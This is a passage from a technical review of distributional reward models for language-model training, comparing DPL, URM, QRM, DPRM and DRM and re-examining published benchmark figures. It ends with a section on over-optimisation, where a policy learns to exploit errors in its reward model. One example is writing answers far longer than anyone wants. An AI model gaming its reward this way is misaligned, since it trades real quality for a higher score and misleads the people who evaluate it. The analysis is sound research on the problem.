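leaving out a constant. With ratings split between 0 and 4, the loss is lowest at a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. This bell curve peaks at 2 and puts 38% of its probability between 1 and 3, where there are no ratings at all. It also puts 32% outside the scale. A single bell curve can represent how far apart the raters are, but not that they form two groups.

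Another version of URM draws a random reward from the bell curve and minimises its squared distance from the rating R. On average this loss equals (μ − R)² + σ², so it is lowest when the spread σ is zero. Lou and colleagues report that the spread shrank to a magnitude of about 0.01 in training. This version scored higher on RewardBench, but they used the likelihood version to study uncertainty because its spread fits the variation in the ratings.

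### Categories

A categorical model assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can put half the probability on 0 and half on 4. DPL's categorical model also learns from pairs. To compute the loss, it adds up the probability of every combination in which the winner's score is higher, adds half the probability of each tie, and takes the negative logarithm of the total. If A is split evenly between 0 and 4 and B always gets 2, A wins with probability 0.5.

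*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses six categories that combine helpfulness with harmlessness. Its model, DPRM, learns to predict the share of people who would choose each category.

| Category | Reward |
|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 |
| Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| Helpful, harmful | −1 |
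| Neutral, harmful | −1.5 |
| Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for categories, ignores how far apart the categories are. DPRM uses an optimal transport loss, which measures how much probability must move between categories, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the target. Each move adds the amount of probability moved multiplied by the difference in reward between the two categories, and the loss is the smallest possible total.

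Suppose 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless and 10% find it neutral and harmless. The loss is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 if the model puts that 10% on "not helpful, harmless", and 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 if the model puts it on "not helpful, harmful". Cross-entropy would penalize both mistakes equally.

However, the reward table gives both "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" a reward of −1, so moving probability between them doesn't change DPRM's loss. Training with this loss therefore cannot make the model distinguish a useless response from a dangerous one that answers the question.

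Li and colleagues had no real data on crowd preferences, so they used a commercial language model to estimate the distributions, partly by having it play personas. DPRM's output therefore reflects that model's estimates of how people disagree. Any categorical model is also limited by its categories. If the possible scores are 0, 2 and 4, for example, it can't represent a group of raters who would give a 3.

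### Quantiles

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, describes QRM, which predicts quantiles. The quantile at level τ is the score below which a share τ of the ratings fall. QRM learns each one by minimising the pinball loss. For a rating y and a prediction q,

loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At τ = 0.9, a prediction 1 point too low has a loss of 0.9, while one 1 point too high has a loss of only 0.1. The average loss is therefore lowest when about 90% of the ratings fall below the prediction. For ratings split evenly between 0 and 4, the quantiles below the 50% level are 0 and those above it are 4, so QRM can represent two groups without fixing the scores in advance. However, it gives no information beyond its outermost quantile levels. Wang and colleagues also note that predicted quantiles can cross, for example when the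 60% quantile comes out below the 50% one.

QRM uses linear layers on a frozen backbone to predict a separate set of quantiles for each attribute. A gating network sets each attribute's weight based on the prompt, and QRM takes the weighted average of the quantiles at each level. This isn't the same as mixing the distributions, although Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution. If helpfulness is always 4, safety is always 0 and the weights are equal, a true mixture has half its probability at 4 and half at 0, but the averaged quantiles are all 2. The averaging can therefore hide a conflict between attributes, though QRM can preserve disagreement about a single attribute.

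### Samples from a diffusion head

DRM has no formula for the shape of the distribution. It learns to turn random noise into plausible rewards, in the way that diffusion models turn noise into images. Each training step for one response works as follows:

1. A frozen backbone, taken from the scalar model FsfairX, converts the prompt and response into a vector. The backbone doesn't change, so the system can compute this vector once and store it.
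2. The system mixes the target reward r₀ with random noise ε to get √a × r₀ + √(1 − a) × ε. The number a is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost nothing else.
3. The head receives the noisy reward, the noise level and the stored vector, and predicts ε. The denoising loss is the squared error of that prediction.

Suppose the target is 1, the noise is 0.5 and a = 0.64. The noisy reward is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the head predicts noise of 0.9, its loss is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16, and the recovered reward is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.7 instead of 1.

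The multi-attribute version, DRM-Multi, has 19 rewards per response and ignores those with no rating. The preference version, DRM-Pref, has one reward and an additional term for ranking:

loss = denoising loss + 0.5 × Bradley–Terry loss.

The Bradley–Terry term uses the recovered rewards of the winner and the loser. Wang and colleagues show that this term is an upper bound on the loss for the full distributions. Lowering it therefore tends to raise the probability that the winner's reward exceeds the loser's, though this is not the same as fitting the distributions directly.

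To score a new response, DRM turns 32 random inputs, each a single number or a set of 19 numbers, into 32 reward samples and averages them. In principle, the distribution of samples can take any shape, including two separate groups, but 32 samples give only a rough picture of rare opinions.

DRM also exaggerates the influence of the text. At each step it predicts the noise with and without the stored vector and multiplies the difference by seven. Wang and colleagues chose seven because it ranks responses best on RewardBench 2 (65.6, against 57.6 with no exaggeration). Because of the exaggeration, the samples do not come directly from the distribution the head learned, so their spread may not match the spread in the ratings.

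Wang and colleagues compared DRM-Multi's samples with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. They measured the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance for helpfulness was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that gives every response the same overall distribution of ratings. For correctness, it was 0.85 compared with 1.02, but the baseline was slightly better on two other measures. Even a perfect model would have a distance above zero because each response has only three to five ratings.

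DRM-Multi's samples formed separate groups for 63.2% of the responses with both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of the responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. Separate groups are therefore only weak evidence that people are divided about a response.

### What does the spread mean without ratings?

The denoising loss requires target rewards, which preference pairs lack, so Wang and colleagues construct them for DRM-Pref. They assign 0.5 to every winner and −0.5 to every loser, whether the difference in quality is large or small.

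Suppose responses of a certain kind win a share p of their comparisons. A head that fits the targets perfectly would put probability p on 0.5 and the rest on −0.5. This distribution would have mean p − 0.5 and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)).

| Share of comparisons won | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.22 |

In this ideal case, the mean determines the spread, so the spread adds no information. The two peaks come from the targets, not from two groups of raters. A response that everyone rates as average would have the same distribution as one that half the raters love and half hate, as long as both win half their comparisons. The Bradley–Terry term and the exaggeration at inference will change the actual samples, but neither adds the missing ratings. The comparison with human ratings used DRM-Multi, so it does not validate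 DRM-Pref's spread.

### Disagreement and ignorance

A predicted distribution can be wide because people disagree about a response or because the model hasn't learned how they would judge it. Researchers call disagreement and other randomness in the labels aleatoric uncertainty, and they call gaps in what the model has learned epistemic uncertainty. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

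*RewardUQ* (2026) attributes a reward model's ignorance to its finite training dataset and represents this ignorance with upper and lower bounds on each reward. If response A's reward lies between 0.9 and 1.5 and response B's between 0.2 and 0.6, the difference is between 0.3 and 1.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers A is then between 57% and 79%.

Lou and colleagues estimate ignorance with URME, an ensemble of three URMs trained with different random seeds. One measure is the largest gap between any two of the three rewards. If the models return 1.4, 1.1 and −0.3, the gap is 1.7. Because all three models are trained on the same dataset, they can make the same mistake, which the gap would not reveal.

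| Model | Training labels | What the spread mainly estimates |
|---|---|---|
| DPL | Preference pairs | Disagreement from hidden context |
| URM, likelihood loss | Attribute ratings | Disagreement |
| URM, squared-error loss | Attribute ratings | The model's confidence, according to Lou and colleagues |
| URME, gap between models | Attribute ratings | Ignorance |
| DPRM | Distributions from a language model | Simulated disagreement |
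| QRM | Attribute ratings | Disagreement |
| DRM-Multi | Attribute ratings | Disagreement |
| DRM-Pref | Pairs with constructed targets | How often similar responses win |

The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Lou and colleagues tested URM on multiplication problems with large numbers, which they expected to be unfamiliar to the model, and it predicted a much wider spread than on ordinary prompts. URM's spread is meant to measure disagreement among raters, but informed raters would have little to disagree about here, because the three answers the paper lists, such as 1,426,892 for 233 × 6124, are all correct. The wide spread more likely came from the model's ignorance.

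Averaging ratings before training turns a 0 and a 4 into a 2, which removes the raters' disagreement from the training data. Any spread the model learns must then come from differences between similar responses.

### Choosing with a lower confidence bound

A system can use the spread to avoid risky responses. Wang and colleagues rank candidates by a lower confidence bound, μ − 0.4σ, instead of the mean. Suppose that response A has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while B has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2:

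A: 1.2 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60

B: 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92

A has the higher mean, but B scores higher on the lower confidence bound. If both distributions are bell curves, a random draw for A beats one for B 55% of the time, but A has a 21% chance of a reward below zero and B has almost none. B has the higher bound at any multiplier above about 0.15, so the choice here does not depend on using exactly 0.4. In the best-of-N tests that Wang and colleagues report, the lower-bound rule improved accuracy by less than half a point.

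Siththaranjan and colleagues rank responses more cautiously, by the 1% quantile, which is the score a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The categorical DPL model ranked the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of cases using the mean and 13.4% using the 1% quantile. Helpful but harmful answers have a wide spread of scores because annotators judged them under conflicting instructions.

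Penalising spread does not always disadvantage a minority. With the true utilities from the college example, the grant response has a mean of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 1.24, which gives a lower confidence bound of 1.02. The bound for the other response is 0.64, so the system would still recommend the grant information. A model that learned only from comparisons might not recommend it, because comparisons do not measure how much the grant is worth to the students who need it.

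## Do distributional heads score higher when data and backbone are matched?

In the closest matched comparisons, distributional heads score slightly higher than scalar heads, but no experiment shows that the head causes the difference. In 2024 the quantile model QRM beat the scalar model ArmoRM by 0.4 points on the first RewardBench. In 2026 the diffusion model DRM beat ArmoRM by 3.9 points on an average of six scores. About a third of that lead comes from an inconsistency in how the results table reports one benchmark, and DRM and ArmoRM differ in more than the head.

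### QRM against ArmoRM in 2024

Dorka's comparison of QRM with ArmoRM is close to fully matched. Both models add a new head to FsfairX, a scalar model with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone. Both learn to score 19 attributes from the same eight datasets, then use a gating network trained on preference pairs to weight them. ArmoRM predicts one number for each attribute, while QRM predicts 19 quantiles for each, from 5% to 95%.

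QRM was trained on less data than ArmoRM, which makes its small lead a little more impressive. To save computation, Dorka used at most 60,000 examples per attribute, although UltraFeedback has 240,000 and another of the datasets has 200,000.

| Model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 84.7 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
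| QRM | 91.2 | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 |

These are plain averages of the four RewardBench sections. Dorka lists FsfairX at 83.6, which does not match the average of its section scores and may include the older preference sets.

ArmoRM's attribute data and gating network add 6.1 points to the FsfairX score. QRM's quantiles add another 0.4, which is less than the sampling error of about half a point. Dorka suspects that QRM copes better with conflicting annotations during training, but he did not test this and leaves training on raw conflicting labels to future work. He also writes that the main advantage of his approach lies in using the distribution, not in metrics based on a single number.

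### DRM's results in 2026

DRM also uses FsfairX as its frozen encoder. Wang and colleagues trained DRM-Multi on ArmoRM's 569,000 samples of attribute data and DRM-Pref on 273,000 preference pairs from the Tulu 3 collection. The table gives their published scores.

| Benchmark | ArmoRM (scalar) | FsfairX (scalar) | QRM | URM | DRM-Multi | DRM-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 70.7 | 73.9 | 65.6 | 65.7 |
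| PPE Preference | 60.6 | 63.1 | 57.2 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| PPE Correctness | 61.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.5 |
| RMB | 64.6 | 70.2 | 61.1 | 65.7 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| RM-Bench | 67.7 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 68.1 |
| JudgeBench | 53.2 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| Average | 62.3 | 64.3 | 64.1 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 65.8 |

DRM-Multi scores only 1.9 points higher than FsfairX, which has the same encoder, and that gain combines the effects of a new head and additional training data. Wang and colleagues instead compare DRM-Multi with ArmoRM and QRM, and conclude that, with data and backbone fixed, the head is the source of the improvement. ArmoRM averages 2.0 points less than FsfairX, even though it extends FsfairX.

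### One column with two kinds of score

DRM-Multi's largest lead is on RMB, where it scores 78.0 and ArmoRM scores 64.6. The column is labelled as pairwise accuracy, but ArmoRM's 64.6 is its overall score in *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which averages pairwise and best-of-N accuracy on both helpfulness and harmlessness. DRM's 78.0 covers only pairs, which are easier than best-of-N.

DRM's scores on all four parts appear elsewhere in the paper, so a fair comparison is possible.

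| Part of RMB | ArmoRM | DRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, pairs | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| Helpfulness, best-of-N | 63.6 | 65.7 |
| Harmlessness, pairs | 66.3 | 74.0 |
| Harmlessness, best-of-N | 49.7 | 61.2 |
| Average of the four | 64.6 | 70.4 |

DRM still leads ArmoRM, but by 5.8 points instead of 13.4, and mostly on harmlessness. Its lead over FsfairX on RMB falls from 7.8 points to 0.2 if FsfairX's 70.2 is also a four-part average. That seems likely, because Liu and colleagues, the stated source for most of the baselines, list these same FsfairX and ArmoRM scores in a single RMB column.

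The mislabelled column distorts other comparisons too. It puts InternLM2-7B-Reward ahead of Eurus-RM-7B on pairs, 67.1 to 65.5, but in Zhou and colleagues' results Eurus leads on both pairs (75.6 to 74.7, averaging the two goals) and best-of-N. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025), which tests another design that models reward distributions, avoids this problem by treating RMB's pairwise and best-of-N tests separately.

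Correcting or removing the RMB score changes the order of the models.

| Average | ArmoRM | FsfairX | QRM | URM | DRM-Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 62.3 | 64.3 | 64.1 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| With DRM's four-part RMB average | 62.3 | 64.3 | 64.1 | 66.1 | 65.0 |
| Without RMB | 61.9 | 63.1 | 64.7 | 66.1 | 63.9 |

After the correction, DRM-Multi leads ArmoRM by 2.6 points and FsfairX by 0.7, and URM has the highest average of the five. Without RMB, QRM also moves ahead of DRM-Multi.

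Some of the other baseline scores are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues report 69.2 for ArmoRM on RM-Bench and 59.7 on JudgeBench, while the DRM table lists 67.7 and 53.2. For FsfairX, they report 70.5 and 59.9, while the DRM table lists 71.7 and 56.6. The two teams may have used different settings or different sets of JudgeBench pairs. With Liu and colleagues' scores, DRM-Multi's corrected lead shrinks to 1.4 points over ArmoRM and 0.3 over FsfairX.

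### Other differences between DRM and ArmoRM

DRM-Multi and ArmoRM also combine their attributes differently. DRM-Multi takes a plain average of its 19 attributes, while ArmoRM weights its attributes for each prompt using a gating network trained on preference pairs that DRM-Multi didn't use. If the gating network generalises badly to some prompts, a plain average could score higher on them, whether or not the head is distributional.

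DRM was also tuned on RewardBench 2. The best configuration in the search scored 62.9 with 8 samples and an exaggeration factor of 3.5. The final settings, with 32 samples and a factor of 7, raised DRM-Multi's score to 65.6. ArmoRM still scores higher, at 66.5. Over ten random seeds, DRM-Multi averages 65.1 on RewardBench 2 and 65.9 across all six scores, both slightly below the figures in the main table. ArmoRM's 1.4-point lead over the ten-seed average on RewardBench 2 could be due to chance.

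On PPE Correctness, DRM-Multi's lead over ArmoRM comes almost entirely from code.

| PPE Correctness | ArmoRM | DRM-Multi |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 70.7 | 69.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 54.2 | 65.3 |

The gain was 11 points on code but almost zero on knowledge, mathematics and science. If learning a distribution improved rewards in general, the gains would probably be more even. The change in attribute weights could also explain this pattern, since five of the 19 attributes describe code.

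To isolate the effect of the distribution, researchers could train DRM's 12-million-parameter network to predict a single number for each attribute, using the same stored vectors, data and plain average. Wang and colleagues report no benchmark results for such a model. Their table also has no control for DRM-Pref, which would be a scalar model with the same encoder and Tulu pairs. Training either control would take little compute, since the DRM-Multi head took 1.11 GPU-hours to train and the DRM-Pref head 0.43, once the encoder had processed the data.

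### QRM and URM against the models they build on

DRM and QRM are not matched in data or backbone. The QRM in the table is a later release, QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2. According to Dorka's notes on that model, its backbone is the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and its gating network was trained on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs. DRM uses neither that backbone nor those pairs. DRM and URM are not matched either. URM's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the first version of the same Skywork model as the base, HelpSteer2 as the source of attribute ratings, and Skywork's pairs as the gating data.

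QRM and URM can, however, be compared with the scalar models they started from. Liu and colleagues tested all four in 2025.

| Benchmark | Skywork v0.1 (scalar) | URM, built on v0.1 | Skywork v0.2 (scalar) | QRM, built on v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.5 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| PPE Preference | 62.1 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 57.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 60.3 | 60.4 | 62.5 | 60.3 |
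| RMB | 69.2 | 65.7 | 66.6 | 61.1 |
| RM-Bench | 71.8 | 72.0 | 64.7 | 72.5 |
| JudgeBench | 62.0 | 64.1 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| Average | 70.1 | 69.9 | 69.1 | 68.2 |

Both distributional models average slightly lower than their scalar bases, URM by 0.2 points and QRM by 0.9, even though both learned from additional attribute ratings. QRM changes more on individual benchmarks, gaining 7.8 points on RM-Bench but losing 5.0 on PPE Preference and 5.5 on RMB. Because both the head and the training data changed, these comparisons do not show that distributional heads reduce accuracy. Another QRM release with a Llama 3.1 backbone averages 69.5, so the gap between the two QRM releases is as large as the 0.9-point gap between QRM and its base.

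URM scores slightly higher than its base model on two categories of the first RewardBench, but this improvement disappears in the wider average. In the leaderboard results on Hugging Face, URM scores 88.2 on Chat Hard and 97.0 on Reasoning, compared with 87.3 and 96.2 for its base model.

Distributional heads show no consistent benefit in larger models either. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models derived from Gemma-2-27B, and the ordinary scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, had the best average, at 71.2. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which Wang and colleagues class as a distributional model, averaged 71.0, and the 27B version of QRM averaged 65.0. Liu and colleagues caution that the finding applies only to this series. They also built the scalar models in these comparisons, so an independent test would be useful.

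The high leaderboard positions of QRM and URM are weak evidence that their distributional heads improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench use the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

### Why accuracy tests only the mean

Benchmarks rank responses by a single reward each, so DRM averages its samples and QRM averages its quantiles. Two models with the same averages therefore get the same accuracy, even if one predicts the spread of ratings perfectly and the other predicts no spread. For example, if ratings of response A are split evenly between 0 and 4 and every rater gives response B a 2.1, any model that predicts the means correctly ranks B higher, whether or not it also predicts the disagreement over A.

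A distributional head can score higher only if learning the distribution also improves the mean. It could, because the distribution's details give the head more to learn from. But a scalar head trained to minimise squared error on the same ratings already has the mean as its target. For ratings of 0, 0 and 4, the squared error is lowest at their average, 1.33. A scalar model trained on pairs can also rank responses correctly when raters disagree. If 65% of raters prefer A, a model that fits the Bradley–Terry loss still ranks A first.

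DRM's benchmark scores also depend heavily on the number of denoising steps it uses to draw samples. DRM-Multi scores 65.6 on RewardBench 2 with 10 steps, 51.3 with 50 and 49.4 with 100. More steps should normally follow the denoising process more accurately, so the large drop suggests that the score reflects the particular sampling settings as much as the distribution the head has learned. Wang and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that DRM needs only a few steps.

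### More samples remove DRM's own noise

DRM-Multi scores 56.5 on RewardBench 2 with one sample per response and 65.6 with 32. Scalar models don't need multiple samples because their scores contain no sampling noise, though Wang and colleagues describe the number of samples as a way to improve scoring at test time that scalar models lack.

A single DRM sample equals the model's mean reward plus random noise. Suppose that the mean for A is higher than the mean for B by d, and the samples for each response form a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the system averages N samples per response, it ranks A first with probability

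P(A ranked first) = Φ(d√N / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as before. With d = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, the probability is 66% for one sample and 99% for 32. If A really is better, the extra samples help. If B is better and the model's means are in the wrong order, the extra samples make the mistake almost certain. The accuracy therefore approaches that of the underlying means and cannot go beyond it.

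ArmoRM, a scalar model with the same attribute data, scores 66.5 on the same benchmark with one calculation per response. DRM-Multi's 9.1-point rise therefore brings it roughly level with ArmoRM. DRM-Pref rises only from 64.4 to 65.7, probably because its individual samples are less noisy relative to the differences between responses.

### Rejecting uncertain comparisons

The spread can still be useful outside standard accuracy tests. DRM-Multi's samples lie closer to the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2 than a single predicted reward does, with Wasserstein distances of 0.80 against 1.03 for helpfulness and 0.85 against 1.00 for correctness. Some of this advantage arises because a single point can't match ratings that differ. For example, when half the ratings are 0 and half are 4, even the best single prediction has a distance of 2. The helpfulness figures also need checking, since two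 of the three distances for the single-point baseline are identical to those for a bell-curve baseline.

A more practical test is whether the spread identifies comparisons that the model is likely to get wrong. For each pair, Wang and colleagues estimate p, the probability that a random reward for one response exceeds a random reward for the other, and compute

uncertainty = 1 − |2p − 1|.

If p is 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.2, and if p is 0.55, it is 0.9. The calculation doesn't use the label, since the result is the same whichever response is labelled the winner. In best-of-N selection, the uncertainty is the probability that the second-placed response beats the first. The system then sets aside the most uncertain 30% of decisions, which a developer could send to human reviewers or a slower judge.

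| RMB test | All decisions | Most certain 70% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, best-of-N | 65.67 | 72.15 | 6.48 |
| Harmlessness, best-of-N | 61.24 | 68.23 | 6.99 |
| Helpfulness, pairs | 80.80 | 88.11 | 7.31 |
| Harmlessness, pairs | 73.97 | 78.52 | 4.56 |

For helpfulness pairs, the gains imply that the model is right on about 64% of the pairs it rejects and 88% of those it keeps. The average gain on PPE Correctness is smaller, at 2.8 points, and ranges from 1.0 points in code to 6.2 in mathematics.

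However, the difference between a scalar model's two scores also indicates its confidence. Suppose a scalar model's Bradley–Terry probabilities are accurate, and its preferred response wins with probability 0.95 on 40% of pairs, 0.80 on 30% and 0.62 on the remaining 30%. Its overall accuracy is 80.6%. If the system rejects the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, accuracy rises to 88.6%. This hypothetical model gains slightly more than DRM did on helpfulness pairs, without predicting a distribution.

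Wang and colleagues did not report this baseline for FsfairX, ArmoRM or DRM's own average rewards. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the spread. If every response's reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, p would depend only on the difference between the means, and both methods would reject the same pairs. The distribution therefore helps only to the extent that differences in spread between responses predict mistakes.

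### Cautious choices

The lower confidence bound uses the spread without rejecting any decisions. Wang and colleagues found it more accurate than the plain mean in all nine best-of-N settings they compared, but by less than 0.4 points each time. With 32 candidates on PPE Correctness, it raised accuracy from 57.64 to 57.80, or about four more correct choices in 2,555 if every question counted equally. The settings share many prompts, so the nine gains are weaker evidence than nine independent gains would be.

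Accuracy may be the wrong measure for a method meant to avoid very bad responses. Dorka tested a related idea by training two policies with reinforcement learning. One policy received QRM's average reward. The other received the average of

−e^(−λr)

over the predicted rewards r, where a larger λ penalises low rewards more heavily. With λ = 1, a response that is equally likely to get 0 or 4 has a value of −0.51, while a response that always gets 2 has a value of −0.14. The two have the same average reward, but the second is clearly preferable under this rule.

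The cautious policy ended with higher predicted rewards than the ordinary policy at the 5% to 25% quantiles, and about the same average reward. This suggests it produced fewer very poor responses. But QRM provided both the training reward and the final measurement, and a policy can learn to exploit errors in the model that rewards it. Ratings from people or from an unrelated reward model would be stronger evidence.

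### Training data, cost and a small policy test

Halving DRM-Multi's training data while keeping the same mix of sources lowered its published average from 66.2 to 65.1. Its score fell by 1.7 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.8 on JudgeBench, but only 0.2 on RM-Bench. DRM-Pref, trained on about as many examples as the halved version, averages 65.8. The uncorrected RMB column does not affect these comparisons, because all the DRM scores in it are pairwise.

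Data variety made a much larger difference. A version trained only on UltraFeedback, with 240,000 samples and five attributes, scored 54.6 on RewardBench 2. DRM-Multi trained on half its data, with 284,000 samples and all 19 attributes, scored 63.9. Wang and colleagues credit the wider range of attributes, but the wider mixture also adds safety and code datasets, so new kinds of prompts could account for much of the 9.3-point gain.

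DRM takes 1.63 times as long as FsfairX to score a response, or 1.38 times with five denoising steps instead of ten. Using five steps lowers the average score by 0.3 points for DRM-Multi and 0.9 for DRM-Pref. Running the head alone on stored encoder output takes about 22 milliseconds. The extra time is modest compared with that of a reasoning judge, but the corrected results show only a small gain in accuracy.

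Wang and colleagues also used FsfairX, ArmoRM and DRM-Multi to train policies from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. They trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 62,880 UltraFeedback prompts, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. On MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, the starting model scored 59.4. Training with ArmoRM raised the score to 71.5, with FsfairX to 73.6 and with DRM-Multi to 74.8. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, the starting model and the ArmoRM policy both scored 1.0, the FsfairX policy 1.3 and the DRM-Multi policy 2.0.

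DRM-Multi produced the best policy on both tests, but it beat FsfairX by only 1.2 and 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues report a single score for each policy and no error margins, so the differences could come from chance variation in training or judging. Because PPO received only DRM's mean reward, the experiment tests whether that mean is a better training signal but leaves open whether a policy benefits from knowing the spread.

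All the DRM experiments use one 8-billion-parameter encoder, and Wang and colleagues state that DRM remains untested with other backbone sizes, other model families and larger datasets. They also acknowledge that DRM does not match the strongest open scalar models, such as those in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. None of the distributional models in their table was trained on that series' much larger dataset.

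## Does higher benchmark accuracy train a better policy?

Higher benchmark accuracy usually leads to better best-of-N selection, but it predicts much less reliably which reward model will train the best policy. Very inaccurate reward models train worse policies. Among reasonably accurate ones, the quality of the trained policy also depends on how well the reward model suits the policy and how clearly it separates the responses the policy tends to write.

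### How over-optimisation happens

Reinforcement learning makes a policy more likely to write responses that the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. As training continues, these overrated responses can become so common that quality falls while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

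In one training run, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a judge of the same size and checked the results with a separate 32-billion-parameter judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the larger judge fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings use different scales, so only their directions of change are comparable.

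Random errors alone would not cause such a fall. Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, picking the best of 16 responses gives these average gains over a random response:

| Standard deviation of the error | Pairwise accuracy | Gain in measured reward | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
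| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 65% | 3.95 | 0.79 |

A less accurate reward model overestimates the gain more, but true quality still improves and would keep improving with more candidates. True quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as responses become more unusual. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than anyone wants.

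### The original experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this effect carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

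They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which indicates how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. For best-of-N it has a simple formula:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. With d = √KL, the gold reward followed these curves:

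best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the early improvement, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.00 with about 147 candidates. Lowering β to 0.2 raises the peak to 1.25, with about 1,400 candidates. A more robust reward model therefore gives a larger gain and allows a search over more candidates before the gain starts to fall.

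Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on results they had not yet seen, with 60,000 candidates. The reinforcement learning formula fits less well near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies were more robust, and β fell smoothly with size for both methods. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so almost all the benefit of a larger reward model came from slower over-optimisation.

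More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold reward as one, while four times as much data gave a substantially better result. *RewardBench 2* reports a more favourable result for repetition, as eight of its 18 best reward models used two passes.

Gao and colleagues also asked whether two proxies with the same held-out loss would be equally robust, even if one was larger and the other was trained on more data. They found weak evidence that this was true for best-of-1,000. Held-out accuracy on the right kind of responses may therefore predict best-of-N results fairly well, as it does in the bell-curve example.

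They also found that a 6B policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2B one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Developers often penalise KL divergence to limit over-optimisation. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold reward reached at a given divergence, though the team warn that this may depend on the training settings.

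Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. One such method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a policy on preference pairs by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

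A gold reward model makes such experiments affordable, but they measure only how much the proxy disagrees with the gold model. If the gold model is wrong about what people want, optimising the policy may exploit that error too, and the measurements will not show it.

### The square-root-log law

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one in the September 2026 version of their paper:

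achievable gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

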